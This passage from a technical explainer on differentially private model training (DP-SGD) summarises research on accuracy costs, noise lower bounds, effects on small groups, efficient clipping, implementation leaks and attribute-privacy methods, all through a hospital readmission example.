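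A single training run is weak evidence of either figure. When models were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, accuracy differed by 5.5 percentage points between the best and worst random seeds. Developers can't simply keep the best seed, because the privacy guarantee requires noise that an attacker cannot predict or reconstruct.

Only seven of the 11 methods fully achieved their claimed improvements on other datasets and networks. One of those seven averages the gradients of several altered copies of each photograph before clipping, so each record still contributes a single clipped gradient. In Bao and Bindschaedler's tests, this added 6 points at ε = 8 but only 0.2 at ε = 0.1, where the noise obscures almost everything else.

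Some of the accuracy loss comes from changes made to the network before any noise is added. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each record's values using averages over the whole batch. One record can then affect the gradients of all the others, so clipping no longer limits its influence. Developers usually switch to group normalisation, which uses only the record's own values. Brännvall (2026), in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, made this switch and changed the batch sizes and learning rates. Accuracy fell by 12.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by 27.5 points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, mostly because of the new normalisation layers.

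DP-SGD then lowered accuracy further. Location and Purchase are tables of people's check-ins and shopping, for which Brännvall used simpler networks without normalisation layers.

| Dataset | No DP, after the switch | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 | ε at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.1% | 71.6% | 71.2% | 54.1% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.0% | 27.7% | 26.4% | 9.0% | 6.1 |
| Location | 66.4% | 64.6% | 55.8% | 7.1% | 8.9 |
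| Purchase | 89.6% | 87.3% | 86.4% | 77.3% | 5.7 |

At σ = 1, the Location model lost 59 points of accuracy and the Purchase model lost 12. Much of the difference is probably due to training set size, since Location had about 2,500 records and Purchase about 100,000. With more records, developers can use larger batches at the same ε.

Brännvall also ran membership attacks on these models. On CIFAR-10, at a 1% false positive rate, the best attack identified 15.6% of members without DP, 3.8% at σ = 0.1 and 1.3% at σ = 1. Adding noise at σ = 0.1 lowered accuracy by 5 points but gave no meaningful guarantee, because ε was above 10,000. Raising σ to 1 lowered accuracy by another 17 points and brought ε down to 6.7. Most of the accuracy loss therefore went toward protection against untested attacks. Calibrating the noise to a specific risk, as Kulynych and colleagues did, can recover some of the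 lost accuracy.

### What public pretraining can and cannot do

A pretrained network already has useful features, so it needs fewer private training steps. Developers can also freeze most of its parameters. If the hospital fine-tunes only 10,000 of its model's million parameters, the noise in the first example falls from 1 to 0.1 without increasing the batch size.

Pretraining on public data works best when those data resemble the private data. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, pretrained networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, then fine-tuned them with DP at ε = 3 on rotated photographs. A ResNet, a common type of image network, was 91% accurate with no rotation, 66% at 22.5 degrees, 43% at 45 degrees and 37% at 67.5 degrees. A smaller network fell only from 70% to 49%, so it ended up more accurate than the ResNet. Some of this drop may be unrelated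 to privacy, since rotated photographs could also be harder for a network fine-tuned without noise. In the paper's theoretical model, a large enough mismatch between the public and private data makes pretraining worse than starting from scratch.

A hospital might face such a mismatch if the public records came from a country with different diagnosis codes. The mismatch seems to matter less for text. According to Bao and Bindschaedler, large language models pretrained on general text still do well after private fine-tuning on quite different text.

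The guarantee for the fine-tuned model does not cover the people in the pretraining data. Bao and Bindschaedler point out that pretraining data give better results the more closely they resemble the private records, but are then also more likely to be sensitive. A public collection of hospital records would be ideal for pretraining the readmission model, but the patients in it might object to that use.

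### A lower bound on the noise

Collecting more data does not remove the need for noise. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, consider one epoch (a single pass through the data) made up of M updates. They prove that either

σ ≥ 1 / √(2 ln M)

or some attacker can reach a membership advantage of at least

½ · (1 − 1 / √(4π ln M))

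The second condition is a distance, κ, between the trade-off curve and the line for random guessing. This distance equals the maximum advantage divided by √2. For ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, batches of 256 give roughly 5,000 updates. The noise multiplier must then be at least 0.24, or an attacker can be right 73% of the time. With 5.8 billion images, the minimum falls only to 0.17.

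The proof assumes that every record appears in exactly one shuffled batch. The attacker sees every noisy update and may know everything except whether the target's record is in the training data. If the software instead draws each record independently, the same minimum for σ applies, but the advantage in the second condition shrinks by about a third.

Ertan and van Dijk then trained networks with σ set to this minimum. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet on CIFAR-10 after 25 epochs with shuffled batches.

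| Batch size | σ | No DP | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
| 512 | 0.33 | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| 1,024 | 0.36 | 77.9% | 67.0% |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 54.5% | 48.3% |

Larger batches narrowed the gap from 39 points to 6, but the largest ones left too few updates for either model to learn well. Most of the training settings came from runs without DP, so better tuning might have helped the private models.

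Ertan and van Dijk conclude that DP-SGD cannot combine strong privacy with high accuracy against this attacker. But their bound only sets a minimum amount of noise, and the accuracy lost to a given amount of noise varies greatly. The pretrained CIFAR-10 model at ε = 1 needed far more noise than the minimum and still lost only half a point. Meeting the minimum also doesn't ensure a useful guarantee. In Brännvall's tests, ε fell to single digits only at σ = 1, so developers who want a single-digit ε will usually add far more noise than the minimum.

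### Small groups lose more

A model's overall accuracy can hide a large drop in accuracy for a small group. If a group makes up 2% of patients and the model's accuracy for them falls from 80% to 50%, this lowers overall accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

Xu and Chen identify three causes of such losses in a mathematical analysis of a two-layer image network. They derive an upper limit on each group's error, and the part of it that comes from the noise is proportional to

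noise / (γ · Λ · u)

Here γ is the group's share of the training data, Λ is a clipping factor that shrinks as the group's gradients grow, and u is the strength of the features that identify the correct answer. If one group is a tenth as common as another, it has ten times as much of this error, other things being equal. Clipping increases the error further if the model fits the group badly, because the group's gradients are then large. In the earlier example, clipping removed eight-ninths of the unusual patient's gradient and nothing from anyone else's.

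The analysis makes simplifying assumptions, such as that the features of different groups don't overlap. Results on real images partly match it. When Xu and Chen trained a digit classifier at ε = 3, the digits it misclassified were more often badly written. Unusual examples can therefore be misclassified more often even within a common class. In a test on artificial data, with groups that each made up 11% to 44% of the records, the gaps between groups widened as the noise increased.

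*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy and membership risk separately for groups defined by a sensitive attribute and an outcome. The study used six public datasets, some in several versions, and one artificial dataset. DP reliably reduced membership risk. Some groups kept acceptable accuracy, but others, often the less well represented ones, fell to nearly random accuracy. Their risk may have fallen partly because the model had learned nothing about them.

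Leaving out DP would not clearly be better for these groups. Suleymanov and colleagues cite earlier studies in which under-represented groups were often the easiest targets for membership inference. Bao and Bindschaedler describe a version of DP-SGD that adjusts how much each group's records may contribute, to share the accuracy loss more evenly. Whichever method the hospital uses, it should check accuracy for each group of patients before relying on the overall figure.

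### Why training takes more time and memory

Ordinary training needs only the sum of the gradients in a batch, which software can compute without storing each record's gradient. DP-SGD must compute the length of each record's gradient before clipping it, and the simplest way is to store all the gradients in the batch. With 4-byte numbers, one gradient for a model with 100 million parameters takes 0.4 GB of memory, and a batch of 256 takes 102 GB. For a model with a billion parameters, the same batch would take over 1,000 GB.

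Developers can save memory by processing a batch in smaller pieces. Ertan and van Dijk clipped gradients in groups of 32, added them up and applied the noise once per full batch, which leaves the privacy guarantee unchanged. This reduces storage for the model with 100 million parameters to about 13 GB, but developers still have to compute every gradient.

Bao and Bindschaedler cite earlier measurements in which an epoch of DP-SGD took 10 to 30 times as long as an epoch of ordinary training, but much of this slowdown is avoidable.

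Ghost clipping finds the length of a gradient without building the gradient. Take a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, which has a million weights. For one record, the gradient of each weight is the product of an input value and an error signal, the amount by which the model's error would change if that output changed. The length of the whole million-number gradient is therefore just the length of the list of inputs multiplied by the length of the list of error signals, so 2,000 numbers are enough. The full procedure is:

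1. Run the batch through the network and keep each layer's inputs.
2. Work backwards through the network to get the error signals, and calculate each record's gradient length in every layer.
3. Combine the layers by adding the squared lengths and taking the square root.
4. Give each record a weight of 1 if its gradient is no longer than C, or C divided by the length if it is.
5. Work backwards a second time using the weighted errors, which produces the sum of the clipped gradients directly.
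6. Add the noise and update the model.

The second backward pass takes extra time. A later method, book-keeping, avoids that pass by saving the inputs and error signals from the first one and multiplying them by the weights to get the same sum. According to Bao and Bindschaedler, it nearly matches ordinary training in speed and memory use.

Ghost clipping is less efficient when a layer processes many positions in the same record, such as the words of a document or the patches of an image. It must compare every position with every other, so 1,000 positions need about a million comparisons. Mixed ghost clipping uses the more efficient clipping method for each layer.

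These methods should not affect accuracy, because they compute the same clipped sum. In Bao and Bindschaedler's tests, however, one pretrained network reached 97.3% accuracy with basic clipping and 95.1% with mixed ghost clipping, while another network was equally accurate with both. A difference in the software or settings is more likely to explain the gap than the mathematics.

Speed also depends on the programming tools. Bao and Bindschaedler report that a version of DP-SGD written in JAX, a library that compiles the whole training step in advance, was in some cases 50 times faster than the best alternative. Methods like these matter most for language models, some of which now use DP throughout their training, such as Google's VaultGemma (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*).

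### Random batches and repeated runs

Drawing each record independently makes the batch size vary. With 100,000 records and a 1% sampling rate, batches usually contain about 940 to 1,060 records. Software that compiles a training step for one fixed size has to add blank records or recompile. Picking records at random is also slow when the data do not fit in memory.

Ertan and van Dijk note that many developers therefore shuffle the data but report the ε for independent sampling. The pair cite research showing that shuffling has weaker provable guarantees. Using independent sampling seems to reduce accuracy little, if at all. In their CIFAR-10 test with batches of 1,024, the private model was 67.0% accurate with shuffling and 65.7% with independent sampling. With batches of 512, independent sampling did slightly better.

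Tuning multiplies the training time. If the hospital tries 20 combinations of learning rate, batch size and clipping bound, it has to train the model 20 times. The privacy budgets also add up, to ε = 20 for 20 runs at ε = 1, even if the hospital publishes only the best model. Bao and Bindschaedler describe methods that account for this selection more carefully. The hospital could also choose its settings on public data, if it has a suitable dataset.

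Tuning fewer settings also reduces training time. Automatic clipping removes the need to choose C by dividing each gradient by its own length plus a small constant. Bao and Bindschaedler found that its accuracy was practically the same as that of ordinary clipping. Both methods reached 98.1% (rounded) on handwritten digits and 86.7% on pictures of clothing.

### Software that leaks more than its stated guarantee

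The way the software divides by the batch size can weaken the privacy guarantee. The standard proof covers the noisy sum of the clipped gradients. Dividing that sum by a fixed number is post-processing, which doesn't weaken the guarantee, but many programs calculate the divisor from the data. Wang and colleagues show that this can reveal whether a record is present.

Suppose the software divides by the expected batch size, N·q, where N is the actual number of records. Adding a fifth record to a dataset of four raises the divisor by a quarter, which makes the noise 20% smaller. An attacker who knows all the records can subtract the expected gradient and measure the spread of the remaining noise. A single parameter gives a poor estimate of the spread, but a model with 20,000 parameters provides 20,000 samples of the noise in every update. Dividing by the actual size of each random batch causes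 a similar problem.

Wang and colleagues tested four published DP training methods, three built on Opacus, Meta's open-source library for DP training. Each test compared single updates on four and five images, with σ = 10, and repeated the comparison 10,000 times. All four implementations leaked more than the standard analysis allows. For the three based on Opacus, Wang and colleagues used a version of the library that matches the methods' published descriptions, which was not always the version the methods' developers had used.

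The tests used tiny datasets because this kind of audit is too slow on large ones. For 60,000 images, theoretical calculations by Wang and colleagues show that the three methods that divide by the expected batch size still have noticeably weaker guarantees than claimed. The fourth method divides by the actual batch size, and its guarantee stays close to the claim.

The hospital's training run shows that the leak can matter even with many records. Going from 100,000 to 100,001 records changes the noise by only 0.001%, but a model with a million parameters gives an attacker 10 billion samples of the noise over 10,000 steps, enough to tell the two datasets apart about 76% of the time. The standard analysis of this run at σ = 4 gives a limit of about 55%. The attacker would need to see every update and know every other record, so someone with only the finished model could not do this.

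Recent versions of Opacus round the expected batch size, which serves as a divisor, down to a whole number. Adding one record usually leaves the divisor unchanged. At a 1% sampling rate, for example, 100,000 and 100,001 records both give 1,000. But 99,999 records give 999, so adding one more changes the noise by 0.1%, a hundred times as much as without rounding. An earlier audit found a problem with this rounding only on small datasets, while Wang and colleagues calculate that it can also substantially weaken the privacy guarantee on large ones.

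Dividing by N·q leaks information about membership but not about attributes. Changing Alice's diabetes field leaves the number of records the same, so the divisor doesn't depend on her diagnosis. The hospital can also protect her membership by fixing the sampling rate and the divisor before it counts its records, and checking that its software uses those numbers.

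## Protecting an attribute when DP-SGD is not enough

Before adding other protections, the hospital has to decide what it wants to hide. The earlier comparison of members and non-members can help. If an attack works equally well on both groups, the leak comes from a pattern among patients, and a smaller ε will not reliably stop it.

| The worry | What can help | Is the guarantee proved? | Main cost |
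|---|---|---|---|
| Someone learns that Alice's record was in the training data | DP-SGD, with ε for add/remove adjacency | Yes | Accuracy and training time |
| The model reveals a value in her record | DP-SGD, with ε for substitute adjacency | Yes | More noise for the same ε |
| | Leaving the field out | Yes, for that field only | Whatever the field added to accuracy |
| | Feature-level DP, which protects chosen fields | Yes, for those fields | The other fields and her membership may leak |
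| | Label DP, which protects only the outcome the model learns to predict | Yes, for the outcome | The same |
| Strangers learn a pattern and apply it to her | Attribute privacy, which hides a property of the whole dataset | Yes, under assumptions about the data | Often a great deal of accuracy |
| | Fairness-based fine-tuning | Only against one kind of attack | Accuracy, and data from another group |
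| | Keeping the model's parameters private | No, only measured | Fewer ways to use the model |
| A prediction reveals what was in the query | Smoothing the model's answers | Yes, for small differences between queries | Accuracy, and many model runs per answer |

### Protecting chosen fields

The simplest way to protect a recorded value is to recalculate ε for substitute adjacency, which the hospital can do for a model it has already trained. The resulting guarantee covers every field in the record. If the new ε is too large, the hospital has to retrain with more noise, even if it only wants to hide one field.

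Feature-level DP reduces that drawback by treating part of each record as public. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines it with a function Ψ that picks out the public part of a record. The DP inequality has to hold only for pairs of datasets that differ by replacing one record x with another, x′, where Ψ(x) = Ψ(x′). If only diabetes is private, the two records can differ only in the diabetes field.

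There is also an add/remove version, which compares the real training run with a simulated one that uses everyone else's records but only the public part of Alice's. Converting this version to a substitute guarantee doubles ε, as with ordinary DP.

Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that the limit used by Kulynych and colleagues, 1 − f(baseline), also applies to guesses about the private part, where the baseline is the accuracy of the best guess from the public part alone. If the baseline is 80%, the attacker can be right at most 93% of the time at ε = 1 and δ = 0. But if the hospital treats insulin prescriptions as public, the baseline for diabetes might be 98%, and no ε can lower it. The hospital therefore has to make closely related fields private too.

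The training algorithm splits the loss, which is the error that training tries to reduce:

loss = (loss on the full record − loss on the public part) + loss on the public part

The last term depends only on public information, so its gradient needs no clipping or noise. The term in brackets is often smaller than the full loss, so the algorithm can clip its gradient more tightly and add less noise. The two terms also need separate random batches. If they shared a batch, the public gradient could reveal which records were in the batch, and training would lose the extra privacy from random sampling.

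Mahloujifar and colleagues tested this on the Purchase-100 shopping records, treating the label and 100 of the 600 fields as public. Accuracy was 10 to 20 percentage points higher than with ordinary DP-SGD, reaching 24.2% at ε = 4 and 46.8% at ε = 8. Training on the public fields first and then running ordinary DP-SGD on everything gave 9.2% and 24.6% at the same ε values.

The gain was smaller on Criteo, a dataset of advertising clicks. A model using only the private fields could reach 74% accuracy, compared with about 75% using all the fields, so the public fields added little. Feature-level DP helps most when the public fields contain much of the useful information.

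Feature-level DP also helped an image generator trained on photographs of animal faces, with a blurred copy of each photograph treated as public. On a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, the generator scored 286.7 with ordinary DP at ε = 8 and 101.9 with feature-level DP. It scored 149.1 when trained on the blurred copies alone and 25.2 without privacy protection.

Under feature-level DP, the public part of a record can still identify someone. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of a photograph of the Batmobile, which is recognizable even with its number plate hidden. Feature-level DP therefore does not limit membership inference. It would be a poor choice for a hospital that wants to hide diabetes diagnoses but must also keep patients' other details confidential.

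If no field is public, per-entry DP may be more suitable. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) defines it by comparing datasets that differ in any one field of one record. If k fields differ, the guarantee weakens from ε to kε. For example, if Alice's diabetes, insulin and blood sugar fields all changed together, a per-entry ε of 1 would become 3.

### Protecting the outcome

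Label DP is the special case in which only the label, the outcome the model learns to predict, is private. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to treat it separately. Developers can leave a sensitive input out of a model, but they can't train a classifier without labels. Labels also affect the loss most directly, which makes models especially prone to memorising them.

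The oldest method, randomised response, flips some labels at random before training, as the hospital flipped Alice's published diabetes status in an earlier example. Newer methods keep more of the information in the labels. One uses an earlier model to find the likely labels and chooses randomly among those. Another adds noise to the labels and then uses Bayes' rule to estimate what they were.

Kalemaj and colleagues also show how to audit label DP without changing the training data:

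1. Train a second model on separate data from the same population, or take an earlier version of the model.
2. For each training record, use the second model to generate a plausible false label.
3. Flip a coin to decide whether the attacker sees the real label or the generated one.
4. Let the attacker query the audited model and guess which labels are real, skipping any record they are unsure about.
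5. Convert the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε.

On CIFAR-10 photographs, the audit's lower bounds on ε were between 0.43 and 0.90 for four label DP methods with a claimed ε of 1. At a claimed ε of 10, the bounds were between 1.86 and 2.22, close to the 2.13 to 2.53 for models trained without protection. The audit could therefore reveal a false claim of ε = 1 for an unprotected model, but not a false claim of ε = 10.

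The audit's accuracy also depends on how realistic the generated labels are. If the attacker can recognise them without using the audited model, the audit overestimates the leakage. Kalemaj and colleagues allow for this in their theory, but in their main experiments they assume that the attacker cannot recognise generated labels without the model.

### Leaving the attribute out

If the hospital deletes the ethnicity column before training, the model cannot depend on Alice's value in that column. This is equivalent to feature-level DP with ε = 0 for that field. It also stops attacks that query the model with each possible ethnicity and compare the outputs, because the model has no ethnicity input.

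Deleting the ethnicity column does not remove the information about ethnicity in the other columns. Suppose that 28% of patients are Hispanic, and that 40% of Hispanic patients need an interpreter, compared with 2% of other patients. An attacker who knows these rates and sees that a patient needs an interpreter can guess "Hispanic" and be right 89% of the time. Surnames, districts and languages can also act as proxies, and a model can combine many weak ones.

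Li and colleagues found that deleting the sex field barely affected their attack on gradients. Liu and colleagues inferred people's sex from embeddings of photographs, which have no sex field. An attacker with some labelled patient records could try the same on the hospital's model. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020), in *Attribute Privacy*, cite several earlier attacks that recovered sensitive properties of the training data from models, even though developers had censored those attributes or considered them irrelevant.

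The hospital could delete the proxies too. But if a patient's district predicts both ethnicity and readmission, deleting it makes the readmission model less accurate.

### Hiding a property of the whole dataset

The Pufferfish framework lets the data owner choose what to hide. The owner lists pairs of statements that an attacker should not be able to tell apart, such as "20% of our patients are Hispanic" and "40% of our patients are Hispanic". The owner also lists the probability distributions, θ, that might describe the data. For every pair (s₁, s₂), every θ and every set T of outputs, the algorithm M must satisfy

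Pr(M(X) ∈ T | s₁, θ) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(X) ∈ T | s₂, θ) + δ

The Pufferfish inequality treats both the dataset X and the algorithm as random, whereas ordinary DP treats the dataset as fixed. It therefore also covers what the rest of the data reveal about the secret. With δ = 0, seeing the output can change the attacker's odds between the two statements by a factor of at most e^ε. Pufferfish can guarantee this limit, which DP cannot do in general, because it covers only attackers whose beliefs match one of the listed distributions.

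Zhang and colleagues use the framework to define two forms of attribute privacy. Dataset attribute privacy hides a fact about the records the hospital holds, such as the share of Hispanic patients. Distributional attribute privacy hides a fact about the population those records came from.

For a single published number, such as the readmission rate, their main method adds Gaussian noise with variance

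σ² = 2 ln(1.25/δ) · (Δ/ε)² − V

Here Δ is the most that the number's expected value can differ between values of the secret, and V is the smallest variance the number already has from random sampling. If the right-hand side is negative, the hospital can publish the exact number. The proof requires the number to be normally distributed once the secret is fixed. Zhang and colleagues extend it to approximately normal cases, with a somewhat weaker guarantee.

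Suppose 20% of Hispanic patients return within a month, compared with 10% of other patients. The expected readmission rate is then 12% if the hospital's patients are 20% Hispanic and 14% if they are 40% Hispanic, so Δ is 2 percentage points. For 100,000 patients, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, hiding which share is correct requires noise with a standard deviation of about 9.7 points, which makes the published rate useless. Hiding one patient's outcome with the same kind of noise requires only 0.005 points. More patients would reduce only the second figure. If both groups had the same readmission rate, Δ would be zero and the hospital would not need any noise to hide its share of Hispanic patients.

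Hiding the share of Hispanic patients does not necessarily hide how ethnicity relates to readmission. To hide that relationship, the hospital would have to list it as a secret. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) describes a framework that covers a wider range of properties and requires the data owner to know the relevant distributions only for the secret properties.

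Repeated releases are a more serious problem. Bai and colleagues construct an algorithm that publishes the real dataset next to a random decoy for which the opposite secret is true. It always puts the dataset for which s₁ is true first, so the order doesn't reveal which one is real, and a single release has a Pufferfish ε of zero. But a second release uses a new decoy, so anyone who sees both releases can identify the real dataset because it appears in both.

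Bai and colleagues prove that Pufferfish budgets add up reliably only if the algorithm also satisfies inequalities like those of DP. They recommend starting with a DP algorithm and adjusting its ε to account for how strongly the records are related.

Training a model involves thousands of releases, which makes Pufferfish hard to apply. *Sliced Rényi Pufferfish Privacy* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) adapts DP-SGD by basing the amount of noise on the most that a change in the secret could shift each clipped update. To keep the calculations manageable, it measures leakage along one direction of the output at a time, which makes its guarantee harder to interpret than Pufferfish's. The guarantee also still depends on the listed distributions, and a hospital that could describe those accurately would already know a lot about the pattern it wanted to hide.

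### Fairness and restricted access

An attacker may want to know which population a model was trained on, such as intensive care patients or emergency patients. The defence in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* starts with a model trained on one group and fine-tunes it on another, mixing in some of the original data to prevent forgetting. During fine-tuning, a penalty pushes the model towards equalized odds, meaning it flags the same share of each group among people with the same true outcome.

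The attacker's advantage is then at most Δ_EO · W, where Δ_EO is the largest remaining difference between the groups' flagging rates and W, which is at most 1, measures how much the two possible training populations differ in make-up. The proof covers attacks that compare how often the model gives a positive answer, but not attacks based on the model's accuracy or parameters.

In one experiment, a model learned to predict income from the census records of white people only. It was 15.3 percentage points more accurate for them than for other people, which revealed the group it was trained on. Fine-tuning reduced the gap to 3.7 points but lowered accuracy for white people from 79.7% to 71.1%. In a similar test with men and women, DP-SGD reduced the gap from 14.3 points to between 13.2 and 13.8 at ε = 1, 2 and 5.

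Fine-tuning reduced that second gap to 2.5 points, but most of the improvement came from the extra data, since the gap fell to 4.2 points even without the fairness penalty. When the original training data included just 10% women, the gap was at most 1.6 points before any defence, so a hospital that already trains on a mixed group of patients would gain little protection from this method.

Keeping the model's parameters secret doesn't reduce accuracy, and it blocks attacks that examine the model's neurons, like Jayaraman and Evans's. But it puts no proven limit on what an attacker can infer, and black-box attacks can still work when the attribute strongly affects the prediction.

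### Protecting the person in the query

None of the training methods above protects Carol, whose record the hospital will enter into the model next year. An attacker who sees the model's prediction for her and knows most of her details may be able to work out the rest. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the model give the same answer to similar queries.

Their method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of a query, adds Gaussian noise to each copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose the most common answer has a probability of at least p_A, and every other answer has a probability of at most p_B. The answer then stays the same for every query within a distance of

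R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to the query. If a yes/no field is coded as 0 or 1, changing it moves the query a distance of 1. With σ = 1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 1.28, so the answer doesn't depend on that field. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, R is only 0.52, and the guarantee does not cover a change in the field. The probabilities are estimates, so the calculation can fail with a small probability α, which lets an attacker tell two queries within this distance apart at most 50% + α/2 of the time.

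Jin and colleagues tested this on insurance records with a model that flagged high-risk customers. The attacker knew everything about a flagged customer except their age, and searched for the youngest age at which the model would still flag them. With the upper end fixed at 60, this typically narrowed the customer's age to a range of 23.5 years. With the strongest smoothing, the range widened to 30 years, but the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 84%, and each answer took 5,000 runs of the model. A weaker setting widened the range to 27.7 years and lowered accuracy to 93%.

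Smoothing worked better against a model inversion attack on a face recognition model. It reduced the attack's success from 73% to 21% while keeping accuracy at 98.4%. DP-SGD reduced the attack's success to 17%, but only by lowering accuracy to 61.7%. The ε values for DP-SGD were all above three million, however, so this comparison is weak evidence of how DP-SGD performs at ordinary privacy budgets. Jin and colleagues also found that attackers could still copy a smoothed model by collecting many of its answers.

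Smoothing does not protect ethnicity in the hospital's case. A model without an ethnicity column already gives the same answer regardless of a patient's recorded ethnicity, but its answers can still correlate with ethnicity through other fields.

### Why a useful prediction still leaks

Suppose the hospital had a readmission model that flagged exactly those patients who would return within a month. With the rates above, it would flag 20% of Hispanic patients and 10% of others. An attacker who knew only that 28% of patients were Hispanic could raise that estimate to 44% for a flagged patient. The model satisfies equalized odds, and it leaks ethnicity only because readmission is more common among Hispanic patients.

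To remove this leak, the hospital would have to flag the same share of both groups. Among 100,000 patients, it would make the fewest errors by flagging 10% of each group, but it would then miss 2,800 Hispanic patients who will return, half of all those who do. Flagging 20% of each group would instead wrongly flag 7,200 other patients. The hospital cannot avoid this choice by using noise, fairness penalties or smoothing, because it follows from the readmission rates.

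*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) proves more broadly that when a model's inputs do not fully determine the correct answer, any internal representation that is useful for its task must leak information about attributes other than the task. This holds for any training method.

### A decision for the hospital

Suppose the hospital wants its own doctors to use the readmission model, and an insurer has asked for a copy.

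Whether someone was a patient is confidential, so the hospital trains with DP-SGD. It counts all of a patient's admissions as one record and calculates ε for substitute adjacency. It then trains the model with and without the ethnicity column and finds no difference in accuracy, overall or for Hispanic patients, so it deletes the column. If accuracy for Hispanic patients had fallen without the column, the hospital would have had a reason to keep it and rely on the substitute guarantee. The hospital rejects feature-level DP because it would treat prescriptions and diagnoses as public.

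Next, the hospital repeats the earlier imputation test for an insurer with 500 patient records, with ethnicity as the secret attribute. Suppose the positive predictive value (PPV) is 52% using the insurer's own data alone, 55% with the model's yes/no answers added, and 68% with its activations added. These figures are the same for members and non-members, so lowering ε would be the wrong response.

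The hospital therefore refuses to give the insurer the model or its embeddings. It also withholds individual predictions, because even a perfect yes/no answer would shift the insurer's estimate of a patient's ethnicity, and removing that shift would mean missing many patients who need follow-up care. It gives each patient's prediction only to the doctors treating that patient. They can already see the patient's ethnicity in the medical record, so they learn nothing new about it from the prediction.
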